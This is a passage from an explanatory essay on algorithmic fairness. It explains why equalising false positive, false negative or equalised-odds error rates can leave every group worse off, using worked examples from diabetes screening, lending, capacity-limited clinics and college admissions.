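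They also point out that researchers who study human judges have to rely on inframarginal statistics because they cannot observe a judge's threshold, whereas anyone with access to an algorithm can look up its threshold. But a shared threshold does not rule out discrimination. In one of their examples, 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend. A malicious official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a risk of 20%. With a threshold of 30% for everyone, some Black defendants go to jail and no white defendants do, even though the scores are calibrated.

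An error gap can come from a score that leaves out useful information about one group, and closing such a gap need not hurt anyone. The separability proof compares an equal-rate rule with the rule that makes the best use of the available information, which may not be the rule a clinic or court uses today.

### Diabetes screening

The diabetes example of Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows the same conflict in real data. It uses a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults and estimates risk from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the white Americans have diabetes. At the screening threshold of 1.5%, the FPR, which is the share of people without diabetes who would take a test that finds nothing, is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans.

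These rates are high because the test is cheap relative to the benefit of early treatment. They do not mean that doctors are careless or hold Asian Americans to a stricter standard. Changing the thresholds to equalise the FPRs would cause the same kind of harm as equalising the screening rates.

The paper's thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans equalise the screening rates at 75%. The paper does not calculate the thresholds that would equalise the FPRs, but the FPR is close to the screening rate because most people don't have diabetes. If nearly everyone with diabetes is above the threshold, the FPR at the paper's thresholds would be roughly 72% in both groups.

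The size of the loss also follows from the paper's figures. With a threshold of 1.5%, a test for someone with risk *r* has an expected net benefit of (*r*/1.5% − 1) times the cost of the test, including its inconvenience. Someone with a risk of 2.2% who misses the test therefore loses 0.47 of that cost on average, and someone with a risk of 1% who takes it loses 0.33. Even the people most affected would lose less than half the cost of one blood test, and only about 6% of each group would be affected. The equal-rate policy is dominated by a small margin, which would be larger if the risk distributions were further apart, as they are in the clinic example.

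Equalising the FNR has a similar effect. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses the same survey but a different sample, of 18,000 patients. With a threshold of 1.5%, doctors would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both FNRs to 0.7%.

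Equalizing the rates of missed diabetes would leave both groups worse off. Doctors would miss seven of every thousand white patients with diabetes instead of 17, but to find the other ten, they would have to test all white patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5%, for whom the test isn't worthwhile. If missing a case is serious enough to justify those tests, then the 1.5% threshold is too high, and doctors should lower it for Asian patients as well. Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would lose a worthwhile test, and the number of missed cases per thousand Asian patients with diabetes would rise from less than one to seven.

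### How often does the conflict arise?

The separability proof shows that an equal-rate rule cannot help any group, but such a rule does no harm if the best rule already has equal error rates. In Theorem 9 of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that this would be a coincidence. If risk varies continuously in each group and the best threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every set of risk distributions, no rule that maximises total benefit has equal FPRs. The same holds for equal FNRs, because swapping the labels "sick" and "healthy", and "tested" and "untested", turns one rate into the other. The theorem also covers equalised odds, which requires equal FPRs.

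"Almost every" has a technical meaning. If there were only finitely many types of people, each possible population could be described by a list giving the share of each type. A statement would hold for almost every population if the exceptions took up no volume in the space of all such lists, just as a line takes up no volume in a room. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a version of this idea that also works when risk is continuous.

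The proof relies on even a tiny change in the distribution of risk being able to make the error rates unequal. In the earlier example, both groups had an FPR and an FNR of 20% under a shared threshold of 50%. In the second group, 38% of members scored about 63%. If that share were 40%, the group's FPR would be about 21%.

This example also shows that we can learn little from the theorem about the size of the conflict. A gap of one percentage point violates exact equality, but a regulator who tolerated gaps of up to two points would accept the single threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that the spirit of their critique extends to approximate equality. However, a larger tolerance allows the best rule in more populations and reduces the loss from complying in the others.

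"Almost every" is meant in the mathematical sense, and the exceptions can be ordinary situations. If a disease is so rare that nobody in any group should take the test, the best rule has an FPR of zero in every group, so this case is an exception. Two groups with exactly the same distribution of risk are another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect real groups to differ, because groups defined by race or sex usually differ in many social and economic respects that affect risk. This claim about society is plausible, and the argument that the conflict is common depends on it as much as on the theorem.

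### Equalised odds and overlapping ROC regions

Equalised odds is harder to satisfy than an equal FPR or an equal FNR. To equalise one rate, the clinic can pick a target and find the threshold that meets it in each group. Equalising both rates requires thresholds that put the two groups at the same point on the ROC plot. The groups' curves may cross only in the corners, where the clinic tests nobody or everybody, or at a point that suits neither group. Hardt and colleagues solve this problem with lotteries, a method called post-processing because it changes how the trained classifier's predictions are used but not the classifier itself.

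Consider a classifier that gives only a yes or a no, and two groups that each have a base rate of 50%. The classifier has an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.7 in group A, and an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.9 in group B. It misclassifies 20% of the people in each group, but its errors are mostly false negatives in A and mostly false positives in B.

A decision maker can use such a classifier in four ways in each group: follow it, do the opposite, flag everyone, or flag no one. Each option is a point on the ROC plot. By choosing between the options at random, the decision maker can reach any point in the four-sided region with these points as its corners. Each group has its own region, and a rule satisfies equalised odds only if it puts both groups at the same point, which must lie where the regions overlap.

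In this example, the best point in the overlap has an FPR of 0.25 and a TPR of 0.75. To move group A there, the decision maker follows the classifier but also flags, at random, one in six of the people the classifier left unflagged. The FPR rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9/6 = 0.25, and the TPR rises from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.3/6 = 0.75. To move group B there, the decision maker cancels one in six flags at random, which multiplies both rates by 5/6. The error rate rises from 20% to 25% in both groups.

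With 1,000 people in each group, the lottery changes 100 decisions in each. In group A, a quarter of the people without a flag have the property, so of the 100 people newly flagged, 25 should have been flagged and 75 should not. In group B, three-quarters of the people with a flag have the property, so of the 100 people who lose one, 75 should have kept it. Each group gains 25 correct decisions and loses 75, so each has 50 more errors. Given the classifier's information about them, everyone affected is worse off. The groups had the same base rate and overall accuracy before the lottery.

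Hardt and colleagues find the best common point by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a quantity under constraints. They need to choose only four numbers, two for each group: the chance that someone the classifier flagged keeps the flag, and the chance that someone it did not flag is given one.

A score gives the decision maker more options than a yes-or-no prediction, because each threshold adds an achievable point. The region for each group then consists of everything between the diagonal and the group's ROC curve, with lotteries filling in any dents in the curve. To reach a point inside the region, the decision maker sets two thresholds and flags everyone above the higher one, no one below the lower one, and people in between at random. If only the FNR has to be equal, one threshold per group is enough, without a lottery.

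For every false positive rate, the best true positive rate available under equalised odds is the lowest of the groups' true positive rates at that false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues claim that equalised odds creates better incentives for this reason. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) stresses the drawback that the post-processed predictor performs no better than the original did in its weakest group, and often performs worse. In the example, the original predictor had an error rate of 20% in its weakest group, and the post-processed predictor has an error rate of 25% in both groups.

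If one group's curve lies below the other's everywhere, equal error rates require bringing the better-predicted group down to the lower curve. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, describe this as artificially lowering performance for the best-off group until it matches the worst-off. Suppose the classifier has an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.9 in group A but an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.7 in group B, again with base rates of 50%. The decision maker could leave group B unchanged and bring group A to the same point by replacing the classifier with a coin toss for a randomly chosen half of group A. The error rate in A would triple, from 10% to 30%, and B would gain nothing.

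Group B, whose poor predictions were the reason for the lottery, can also end up with a worse rule than it had before. When base rates differ and each type of error does the same harm in both groups, the group with the higher base rate does better at a point where the rule flags more people. The best point on group B's curve is therefore different for each group, and the common point that does the least total harm usually lies between the two, away from the one that is best for group B.

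Lotteries also mean that two people in the same group with the same score can receive different decisions. Hardt and colleagues confine the lottery to scores between the two thresholds, but Weerts and colleagues point out that nothing in the method limits the distance between them. The lottery can therefore extend beyond borderline cases and, at the extreme, cover everyone in the group. Weerts and colleagues also reject the comparison with tossing a coin when a decision maker cannot choose between two options, because members of another group with the same score may get a definite answer instead of a lottery.

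### Would a cleverer method avoid the loss?

Post-processing is still widely used, although adding errors at random seems a crude way to make a classifier fairer. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for meeting constraints on error rates. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) proposes a new method that works with the error rates directly, but this method searches the same regions and also allows lotteries, so it may not avoid the loss.

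In theory, post-processing does much worse than the best rule with equalised odds only when the score is poor. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible estimate of each person's risk, no rule with equalised odds has a lower average loss than the best post-processed one. If the score is only approximately right, the extra loss is at most proportional to the distance between its ROC curves and those of the ideal score, under a suitable measure of distance.

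Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this on 11,000 models. Most of the data came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with tasks such as predicting a person's income or employment. Some of the models were ordinary, and others came from methods that build fairness into the training data or the training process. These models are hard to compare because one may be more accurate and another fairer, so Cruz and Hardt first removed the effect of any fairness constraint by choosing the most accurate thresholds for each model. They then took the most accurate model and post-processed it to various levels of inequality in error rates. At every level, it matched or beat all the other models.

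Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, not images or text, and they acknowledge that other researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing is far from optimal. They also measured overall accuracy and the gap in error rates, not the harm to each group, so their experiment doesn't show how often equalised odds leaves both groups worse off. But their results suggest that on tabular data like theirs, most of the accuracy lost to equalised odds comes from the constraint itself rather than the choice of method.

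## What changes when the rule may not use group membership?

A group-blind rule gives the same decision to any two people with the same features, even if they belong to different groups. The clinic could combine any rule for group A with any rule for group B, so requiring equal error rates could never help either group. A lender that may not consider race must use one rule for everybody, and the rule that does the least harm overall may be a poor one for some groups. An equality constraint can then help a group, but it can also do more harm than it would if the lender could consider group membership.

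### Why many rules are blind

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions that explicitly depend on race or sex. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) point out in *Fairness May Backfire* that laws of this kind also cover the choice of threshold, so a lender cannot equalise error rates by requiring different scores from Black and white applicants. In other cases, the organisation lacks data on group membership because it never collected them, the applicant declined to answer or the law restricts such questions. Medicine is often an exception, since the risk of a disease can depend on sex or ancestry.

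The ban on using race or sex still stands, but federal pressure to equalise outcomes has weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, the unequal effect of a rule that looks neutral (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in October over the change (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Mortgage lenders want a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it forces them into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026).

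A blind rule must ignore group membership when deciding each new case, but its designer can still know about it. To equalise error rates, the designer needs to know who belonged to which group in at least some past cases.

### One rule for two groups

For any set of features, a blind rule can respond only to the average risk across the groups, and that average may be misleading for both groups. Liang and colleagues give an example from lending. People with high incomes may move often for new opportunities, and people with low incomes may move often because landlords evict them. Frequent moves would then be a good sign for high-income applicants and a bad sign for low-income applicants. The table shows invented repayment rates, with 100 applicants in each of the four combinations of income and moving frequency.

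| | Frequent movers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 40% |
| Low income | 40% | 70% |
| **Both groups together** | 60% | 55% |

If a bad loan and a wrongly refused loan do equal harm, the lender should lend to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. A lender that cannot use income therefore lends to everybody, making 80 errors in the high-income group and 90 in the low-income group. This is the best overall rule that ignores income, but each group would have fewer errors under a different rule of that kind. The high-income group would have 60 if the lender lent only to frequent movers, and the low-income group would have 70 if it lent only to the others.

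Equalising harm can now help one group. If the lender refuses one in eight frequent movers at random, each group has 87.5 errors on average, which is 7.5 more than before for the high-income group and 2.5 fewer for the low-income group. But no constraint on blind rules can reduce errors in both groups, because the lender was already making the fewest total errors possible with a blind rule.

### Selection rates and harm

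Yang and colleagues study how limiting the gap between groups in TPR, FPR or overall selection rate changes that rate in each group. They compare the rule with the lowest average cost to the rule with the lowest average cost among those that stay within the limit. Selection means a favourable decision, such as a loan, and the group with the higher rate counts as advantaged. Because they study the best possible rules, their results don't depend on a particular training method or on the noise in a small sample. They assume that risk varies continuously, but not that it follows a particular distribution.

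With group-aware rules, equalising a rate raises the threshold for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged group. The rate therefore falls in the first group and rises in the second, although it may stay the same in one of them. A tighter limit on the gap moves the rates further in these directions. Yang and colleagues describe this as an improvement for the disadvantaged group, which seems to contradict the clinic example, where equal FPRs left both groups worse off.

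The clinic is consistent with the theorem, which covers how many people are selected but not whether selection is good for them. The FPR fell in group A, where it had been higher, and rose in group B, but A lost tests that were worthwhile and B gained tests that weren't.

Yang and colleagues prove that the PPV falls or stays the same in the disadvantaged group, because the newly selected people are less likely to have the property than those selected before. In lending, more of the group's borrowers may default, which damages their credit and makes the group look riskier. In the advantaged group the PPV rises, but some people who would have repaid no longer get loans.

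If a loan benefits everyone who gets one, even those who default, a higher selection rate makes a group better off. In that case, the usual threshold of a lender that cares about defaults isn't the best one for either group, because it excludes some applicants. An equality constraint can therefore help the disadvantaged group.

### When both rates fall

When a rule may not use group membership, the equalised rate can fall in both groups. Suppose a lender can sort applicants into only three cells. The table shows how many applicants in each cell would repay and how many would default.

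| | Group 1 (repay / default) | Group 0 (repay / default) | Share who would repay, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cell | 40 / 10 | 40 / 10 | 80% |
| Middle cell | 40 / 35 | 20 / 15 | 55% |
| Bottom cell | 20 / 100 | 40 / 100 | 23% |

Both kinds of error count equally, so the best blind rule lends to the top and middle cells. It lends to 80 of the 100 people in group 1 who would repay and 60 of the 100 in group 0 who would.

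To equalise the TPRs, the lender has to treat the middle and bottom cells alike. The middle cell contains 40 good borrowers from group 1 and 20 from group 0, while the bottom cell contains 20 from group 1 and 40 from group 0. Lending to the bottom cell as well would close the gap but add 140 errors, because 200 of its members would default and only 60 would repay. Refusing the middle cell would also close the gap, and would add only ten errors. Among blind rules with equal TPRs, the one with the fewest errors lends to the top cell alone.

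| | Best blind rule | Cheapest blind rule with equal TPRs | Cheapest group-aware rule with equal TPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TPR** (groups 1, 0) | 80%, 60% | 40%, 40% | 60%, 60% |
| **Errors** (groups 1, 0) | 65, 65 | 70, 70 | 67.5, 65 |

Both groups are worse off under the blind rule with equal TPRs, whether we count errors or loans. The number of loans falls from 125 to 50 in group 1 and from 85 to 50 in group 0. The PPV rises to 80% in both groups, so a lender that looked only at the share of its borrowers who repay would think the change had succeeded.

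If the lender could use group membership, it could equalise the TPRs by refusing a randomly chosen half of group 1's members in the middle cell. Group 1 would have 2.5 more errors on average, and group 0 would have no more than before. In this example, equalising the TPRs adds more errors in both groups when the rule must be blind. Without the equality requirement, blindness adds no errors, because more than half of the middle cell would repay in both groups, so the best blind rule is also the best rule for each group separately.

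### Masked candidates

People in group 0 lose loans here because the lender cannot tell them apart from people in group 1. Yang and colleagues call features "advantaged-like" if selecting people with those features widens the gap, and "disadvantaged-like" if selecting them narrows it. When the constraint is on the TPR, features are advantaged-like if they are more common among the advantaged group's positives than among the other group's. The middle cell is advantaged-like because it contains 40% of the good borrowers in group 1 but only 20% of those in group 0.

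"Masked candidates" are people whose features are more typical of the other group. The 35 members of group 0 in the middle cell are masked. When the lender refuses that cell to close the gap, they all lose their loans, including 20 who would have repaid. The constraint is meant to help group 0, but it hurts these members because they resemble group 1. If the lender accepted the bottom cell instead, masking would help the 120 members of group 1 there, who would get loans because they resemble group 0.

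The general condition compares the cost of closing the gap by refusing people with the cost of closing it by accepting more. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that someone with features *x* has the property, and let *c* be the usual threshold. Yang and colleagues use the fact that the best blind rule under a constraint selects someone when

*r*(*x*) > *c* + *λν*(*x*).

The number *λ* is zero without a constraint and moves away from zero as the constraint tightens. For the TPR, *ν*(*x*) is the share of group 1's positives who have features *x*, minus the share of group 0's positives who have them, divided by the share of all applicants who have them. If group 1 is advantaged, *λ* is positive, so the threshold rises for features that are more common among group 1's positives and falls for features that are more common among group 0's.

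As *λ* grows, the decision for people with features *x* changes when *λ* reaches

*ζ*(*x*) = (*r*(*x*) − *c*) / *ν*(*x*).

This ratio is the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed when the decision changes. It is 0.053 for the middle cell and 0.745 for the bottom cell, so accepting the bottom cell loses 14 times as much accuracy as refusing the middle one for the same reduction in the gap. Yang and colleagues prove that neither group's rate can rise if every advantaged-like feature has a ratio less than or equal to that of every disadvantaged-like feature. Neither group's rate can fall if every advantaged-like feature has a higher ratio than every disadvantaged-like feature.

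The condition for both rates to fall holds only if the original rule selects nobody who looks disadvantaged, because even one such person would have a negative ratio and violate the condition. Likewise, the condition for both rates to rise holds only if the original rule selects everybody who looks advantaged. Few real groups of applicants will meet either requirement. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and both rates can also move together when the people whose decisions change make up similar shares of the two groups.

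When either condition holds, a tighter limit on the gap always moves both rates further in the same direction. In the example, with a limit of ten percentage points, the lender would accept half the middle cell at random, giving TPRs of 60% and 50%. If neither condition holds, a group's rate may fall under a loose limit and then rise above its original level under a tighter one, so a regulator cannot assume that a small step towards equality will have the same kind of effect as a large one.

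### When both rates rise

A small change to the example makes both rates rise. Keep the same numbers of good borrowers, but suppose each group has only five defaulters in the middle cell and 35 in the bottom cell. There may also be a fourth cell, where everyone would default and nobody gets a loan. Only 46% of the bottom cell would repay, so the best blind rule still refuses it, and the TPRs are still 80% and 60%. Refusing the middle cell would now add 50 errors, while accepting the bottom cell would add only ten. The blind rule that equalizes TPRs with the fewest errors therefore accepts the bottom cell, which raises both TPRs to 100%.

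Requiring equal error rates lowers errors from 55 to 50 in group 0 but raises them from 35 to 50 in group 1. In the bottom cell, 53% of group 0 would repay but only 36% of group 1. The original rule could not use group membership, so it refused both groups based on their average repayment rate. Group 0 gains from the constraint because most of its applicants in that cell would repay. Group 1 also gains if every loan is a benefit, but not if a bad loan does as much harm as a wrongly refused one.

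### When lower accuracy for both groups can be justified

Someone who cares about equality as well as accuracy might consider a smaller gap worth more errors in both groups. Liang and colleagues work out when that trade could be worthwhile. Their fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of outcomes that no available rule dominates when outcomes are compared on both the gap and each group's error. Its shape depends on which group has the lower error under each group's own best rule.

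Inputs are "group-balanced" if each group has the lower error under its own best rule. The lending example with frequent movers is group-balanced. The best rule for the high-income group has an error of 30% in that group and 65% in the low-income group. The best rule for the low-income group has an error of 35% in that group and 70% in the high-income group. Inputs are "group-skewed" if the same group has the lower error under both groups' best rules.

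On a graph with one group's error on each axis, the errors are equal along the diagonal. With balanced inputs, the two groups' best rules are on opposite sides of the diagonal. The ordinary Pareto frontier between them crosses it, and each step along that frontier helps one group and hurts the other. The fairness-accuracy frontier is then the same as the Pareto frontier. With skewed inputs, both rules are on the same side. The fairness-accuracy frontier then continues past the end of the Pareto frontier towards the diagonal, and along this stretch both groups' errors rise while the gap between them shrinks.

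Liang and colleagues illustrate skewed inputs with a yes-or-no score that is right for 75% of one group and 67% of the other. Half of each group has the property. Following the score gives both groups their lowest possible error rates, 25% and 33%. A blind designer can narrow the gap only by departing from the score at random, which adds errors in both groups. The gap closes only when both error rates reach 50%, the same as tossing a coin for everyone. A designer who could use group membership could keep the second group's error rate at 33% and raise the first group's to match.

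In the published version of their paper, Liang and colleagues state the general result that reducing accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. "Justified" means only that someone whose preferences respect their ordering could choose it. The other half of the result is harder to dispute. If the inputs are balanced, a rule that raises both groups' errors to narrow the gap cannot be the best choice for anyone whose preferences respect that ordering, however much weight they give to equality.

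Inputs may be balanced because some features mean different things in different groups, or because separate features are informative about each group. Inputs are likely to be skewed when the data are better for one group, such as when hospitals keep more accurate records of high-income patients. They are also skewed when group membership adds no information beyond the other features, unless the groups happen to have equal errors already. When membership adds no information, the same rule is best for both groups, so ignoring membership does not reduce accuracy. However, a rule that ignores membership can then narrow the gap in errors only by departing from the rule that is best for both groups.

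A ban on using group membership therefore has different effects in the two cases. Liang and colleagues consider a regulator who controls what information lenders or hospitals receive, but not how they use it. If the inputs are balanced and the groups' best rules differ, the ban hurts every regulator whose preferences respect the ordering. In the example with frequent movers, access to income would allow error rates of 35% in both groups, compared with about 44% under the equal-error blind rule. If the inputs are skewed, some regulators lose nothing from the ban. For example, a regulator who cares only about the worse-off group would follow the yes-or-no score with or without knowing group membership.

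These results use the same measure for accuracy and equality, but a constraint on the TPR uses a different one. In the three-cell example, the inputs are skewed towards group 1, since the same rule is best for both groups and group 1 has the lower error rate. The equal-TPR rule raises the groups' error rates from 26.5% and 28.9% to 28.6% and 31.1%, which slightly widens the gap, so even someone willing to accept more errors in both groups to narrow the gap would reject it. Only someone who cares about the gap in TPRs for its own sake could prefer this rule. Liang and colleagues extend their framework to allow separate measures of accuracy and fairness, and the equal-TPR rule is on the frontier under that extension.

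They also test two hospital datasets. In one, with 48,784 observations of Black and white patients, the algorithm predicts who will have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. The best rule for Black patients has an error rate of 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for white patients. The best rule for white patients has error rates of 4.9% and 1.8%. Both rules make fewer errors for white patients, so the inputs are skewed towards that group, and with linear algorithms the main way to narrow the gap is to raise both groups' errors. Liang and colleagues note that this pattern fits inputs that predict illness better for white patients. But part of the gap reflects how common severe illness is in each group, which better records would not change. A rule that flagged nobody would be wrong for about 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients.

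The other dataset has 101,766 observations of patients with diabetes, and the algorithm predicts who will return to hospital. The error is about 39% for both women and men under either group's best rule, so there is almost no gap between them. On both datasets, allowing a separate algorithm for each group made little difference to designers who wanted only the fewest errors or only the smallest gap, and helped most those who cared about both.

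## When is a rule with equal error rates Pareto efficient?

The proof that equal error rates can never help any group also assumed that the clinic had enough tests for everyone and that testing one patient did not affect anyone else. The examples assumed that the clinic's rule did not change how people behaved and that its risk estimates were right. When one of these assumptions fails, a rule with equal error rates can be Pareto efficient, and is sometimes better than the rule that appears to make the fewest errors.

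### Capacity limits

Suppose a clinic can test only 200 people. Group A has 100 people with an 80% risk of being sick and 100 with a 40% risk. Group B has 100 people with a 30% risk and 100 with a 15% risk. As before, a missed case does 9 units of harm and a needless test does 1, so a test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 10%, which here means everyone.

To find the most cases, the clinic gives all 200 places to group A. It finds all 120 sick people there and none of the 45 in group B. To equalise the FNRs instead, it gives 100 places to the people in A with an 80% chance of being sick and 100 to the people in B with a 30% chance. It finds 80 of the 120 cases in A and 30 of the 45 in B, so it misses a third of the cases in each group.

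The equal-FNR rule finds ten fewer cases in total, but neither rule dominates the other, because harm rises from 80 to 380 in group A and falls from 405 to 205 in group B. The table also includes the rule that equalises the FPRs and the best rule that equalises both rates.

| | Most cases | Equal FNRs | Equal FPRs | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Places** (A, B) | 200, 0 | 100, 100 | 117, 83 | 107, 93 |
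| **Cases found** (A, B) | 120, 0 | 80, 30 | 87, 25 | 74, 28 |
| **FNR** (A, B) | 0%, 100% | 33%, 33% | 28%, 45% | 38%, 38% |
| **FPR** (A, B) | 100%, 0% | 25%, 45% | 38%, 38% | 42%, 42% |

The first three rules are all efficient. The clinic could start with every place in group A and move them to group B one at a time, each time dropping the lowest-risk person still tested in A and adding the highest-risk person not yet tested in B. Every split it reaches is efficient, because the only way to do better for one group is to take a place from the other. As places move, the FNR rises from zero in A and falls from 100% in B, so the two must be equal at some split. The FPRs must also be equal at some split, but a different one.

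To equalise both error rates, the clinic has to test some lower-risk people in A ahead of higher-risk ones. Under the best such rule, 22 people in A with an 80% risk go untested while about 30 with a 40% risk are tested. If the clinic gave A's 107 tests to the people with the highest risk, it would find 83 cases in A instead of 74, without making B worse off. The equal-FNR rule is also better for both groups, with the same 200 tests.

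A capacity limit can keep an equal-rate rule Pareto efficient only if the people who get the places can benefit from them. Suppose a test were worthwhile only above a risk of 35%. Exactly 200 people, all in group A, would then need one, and the clinic could test them all within its limit. The equal-FNR rule would deny a useful test to 100 people in A and give a harmful one to 100 people in B, so both groups would be worse off, as they were when the clinic had tests for everyone.

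### Efficient but expensive

A rule can be efficient and still waste most of a clinic's capacity. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 100 sick members, and a clinic can test 100 people in total. The clinic knows who is sick in group A but cannot tell who is sick in group B, so it treats everyone in B as having a 10% risk. It could find 100 cases by testing the sick people in A. To equalise the false negative rates, it has to test about nine sick people in A and 91 people in B, which finds about nine cases in each group, or 18 in total. This rule is still Pareto efficient, because the clinic cannot find more cases in one group without taking tests from the other.

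Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, show that this loss has no upper limit. In the example, if only 1% of each group were sick and the clinic had ten places, an equal FNR would reduce the expected number of cases found by a factor of 50. They also find that when base rates are equal, equal opportunity often gives most of the places to the group the decision maker knows less about. Hardt and colleagues proposed the constraint partly to make up for poor information about a group, but when capacity is tight, it can allocate places where they find the fewest cases.

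Equal opportunity has a better justification when it coincides with max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Bachmat and Livni Navon measure a group's benefit by the number of cases found per member, which equals the base rate times the TPR. If the base rates are equal, equalising the TPRs also equalises the benefits. The two rules then coincide if the clinic uses every place, each group could benefit from more places, and the clinic can choose from a wide enough range of rules. In the 200-place example, the base rates are 60% and 22.5%, so the rules differ. Max-min fairness would give group B about 153 places and find 38 cases in each group, far fewer in total than the 110 that the clinic finds with equal FNRs.

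Bachmat and Livni Navon also propose a weaker constraint, for which the loss in cases found is bounded. For each group, it counts only the cases the clinic could have found by giving that group every place. With 100 places, that means 100 cases in the well-understood group and ten in the other, so each group gets 50 places and the clinic finds 55 cases.

### The theorem about college admissions

The failure of equalised odds in the 200-place example is an instance of a general result. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves it for a college with a limited number of places, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and colleagues) restates it. The stakeholders are again the admissions committee members, who here want more graduates and more students from a disadvantaged target group.

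Here the decision can change the outcome, since a rejected applicant may graduate from another college or not at all. The theorem therefore uses causal versions of the parity criteria. The most important is counterfactual equalised odds, which requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

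- Each stakeholder assigns a value to admitting each applicant, and judges a policy by the total value of the applicants it admits.
- Stakeholders agree about which applicants are worth admitting at all, and rank the applicants within each group in the same order. They can disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups.
- Values vary smoothly, so no sizeable block of applicants has exactly the same value.
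- Every group can contain applicants who are worth admitting.

Under these assumptions, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that stays within the capacity limit and satisfies counterfactual equalised odds is strongly Pareto dominated. This means there is another policy within the limit that every stakeholder prefers.

A Pareto efficient policy generally cannot equalize both error rates because it has too few thresholds to meet all the requirements. An efficient policy has to admit applicants in order of value within each group, because every stakeholder would prefer a stronger applicant to a weaker one from the same group. With two groups, the policy therefore has two thresholds. If the college must fill its places, choosing one threshold determines the other. Requiring equal admission rates among future graduates then fixes both thresholds, so equal rates among the other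 applicants would be a coincidence. The proof shows that a slight change in the characteristics of those other applicants would make their admission rates unequal without affecting the rates among future graduates. Extra groups do not help, since each adds one threshold but two equalities.

Equalising a single rate sets only the one threshold that is still free. Corbett-Davies and colleagues state that the theorem does not hold for equal FPRs alone, and the same counting argument applies to equal FNRs. The table lists which criteria the theorem covers.

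| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Almost always strongly dominated? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Admission rates among those who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not | Yes |
| Equalised odds | The FPR and the FNR | Yes, by a corollary |
| Conditional principal fairness | Admission rates among applicants with the same chosen features and the same outcomes whether admitted or not | Yes |
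| Counterfactual and path-specific fairness | An applicant's chance of admission if their race, and all or some of its effects, had been different | Yes |
| Equal FPRs alone | The FPR | No |
| Demographic parity | The share admitted | No |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | The share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted | Not in general |

A criterion that the theorem doesn't cover can still lead to a Pareto inefficient policy. Suppose the target group is less likely to graduate on average, and the college starts with a single threshold on the chance of graduating. The rejected applicants from the target group would then typically have a lower graduation rate than the other rejected applicants. To satisfy counterfactual predictive parity, the college would have to raise that rate by rejecting stronger applicants from the target group. It would end up with both fewer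 students from the target group and fewer graduates, an outcome nobody on the committee wants. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this for a standard family of distributions.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also simulated a million applicants to a college with places for a quarter of them. The target group had fewer educational opportunities and lower test scores. For each of the five causal criteria they tried, another policy admitted more of the target group and produced a higher total on the index of academic preparation. Only lotteries that gave every applicant the same chance of admission satisfied counterfactual fairness.

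### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about stakeholders' preferences, but part of its reasoning also applies to groups of applicants. If a policy fills every place and every applicant is worth admitting, the college can improve it by giving each group as many places as before but admitting stronger applicants within the group. Both groups then have at least as many graduates, just as the clinic found more cases in group A when it tested that group's members in order of risk. The applicants who lose their places are still worse off. In a clinic, by contrast, someone at low risk loses less by giving up a place than someone at high risk gains.

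The first two assumptions exclude some reasonable stakeholders. A committee member who values equal error rates for their own sake cannot express this by assigning a value to each applicant, because equality is a property of the whole policy. So the theorem does not imply that this member is wrong to prefer equalised odds. The assumptions also exclude a committee in which one member cares most about grades and another about musical talent, since the two members would rank applicants from the same group differently. The more stakeholders disagree, the harder it is to find a policy that all of them prefer.

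The third assumption matters too. Nilforoshan and colleagues construct a case in which the places run out partway through a large block of applicants whom the committee values equally, but whose other features help to predict whether they will graduate. The college can choose among them so as to equalise both error rates without making any stakeholder worse off. This remains true if the distribution changes slightly. The 200-place example also has blocks of people, but everyone in a block has the same risk, so the clinic has no further information to help it choose among them.

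### When errors fall on other people

A court detains defendants mainly to protect other people, whereas diabetes screening benefits the patients themselves. Screening for infectious diseases lies in between, because a test can also protect people who never take it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that people often disagree about the value of such policies.

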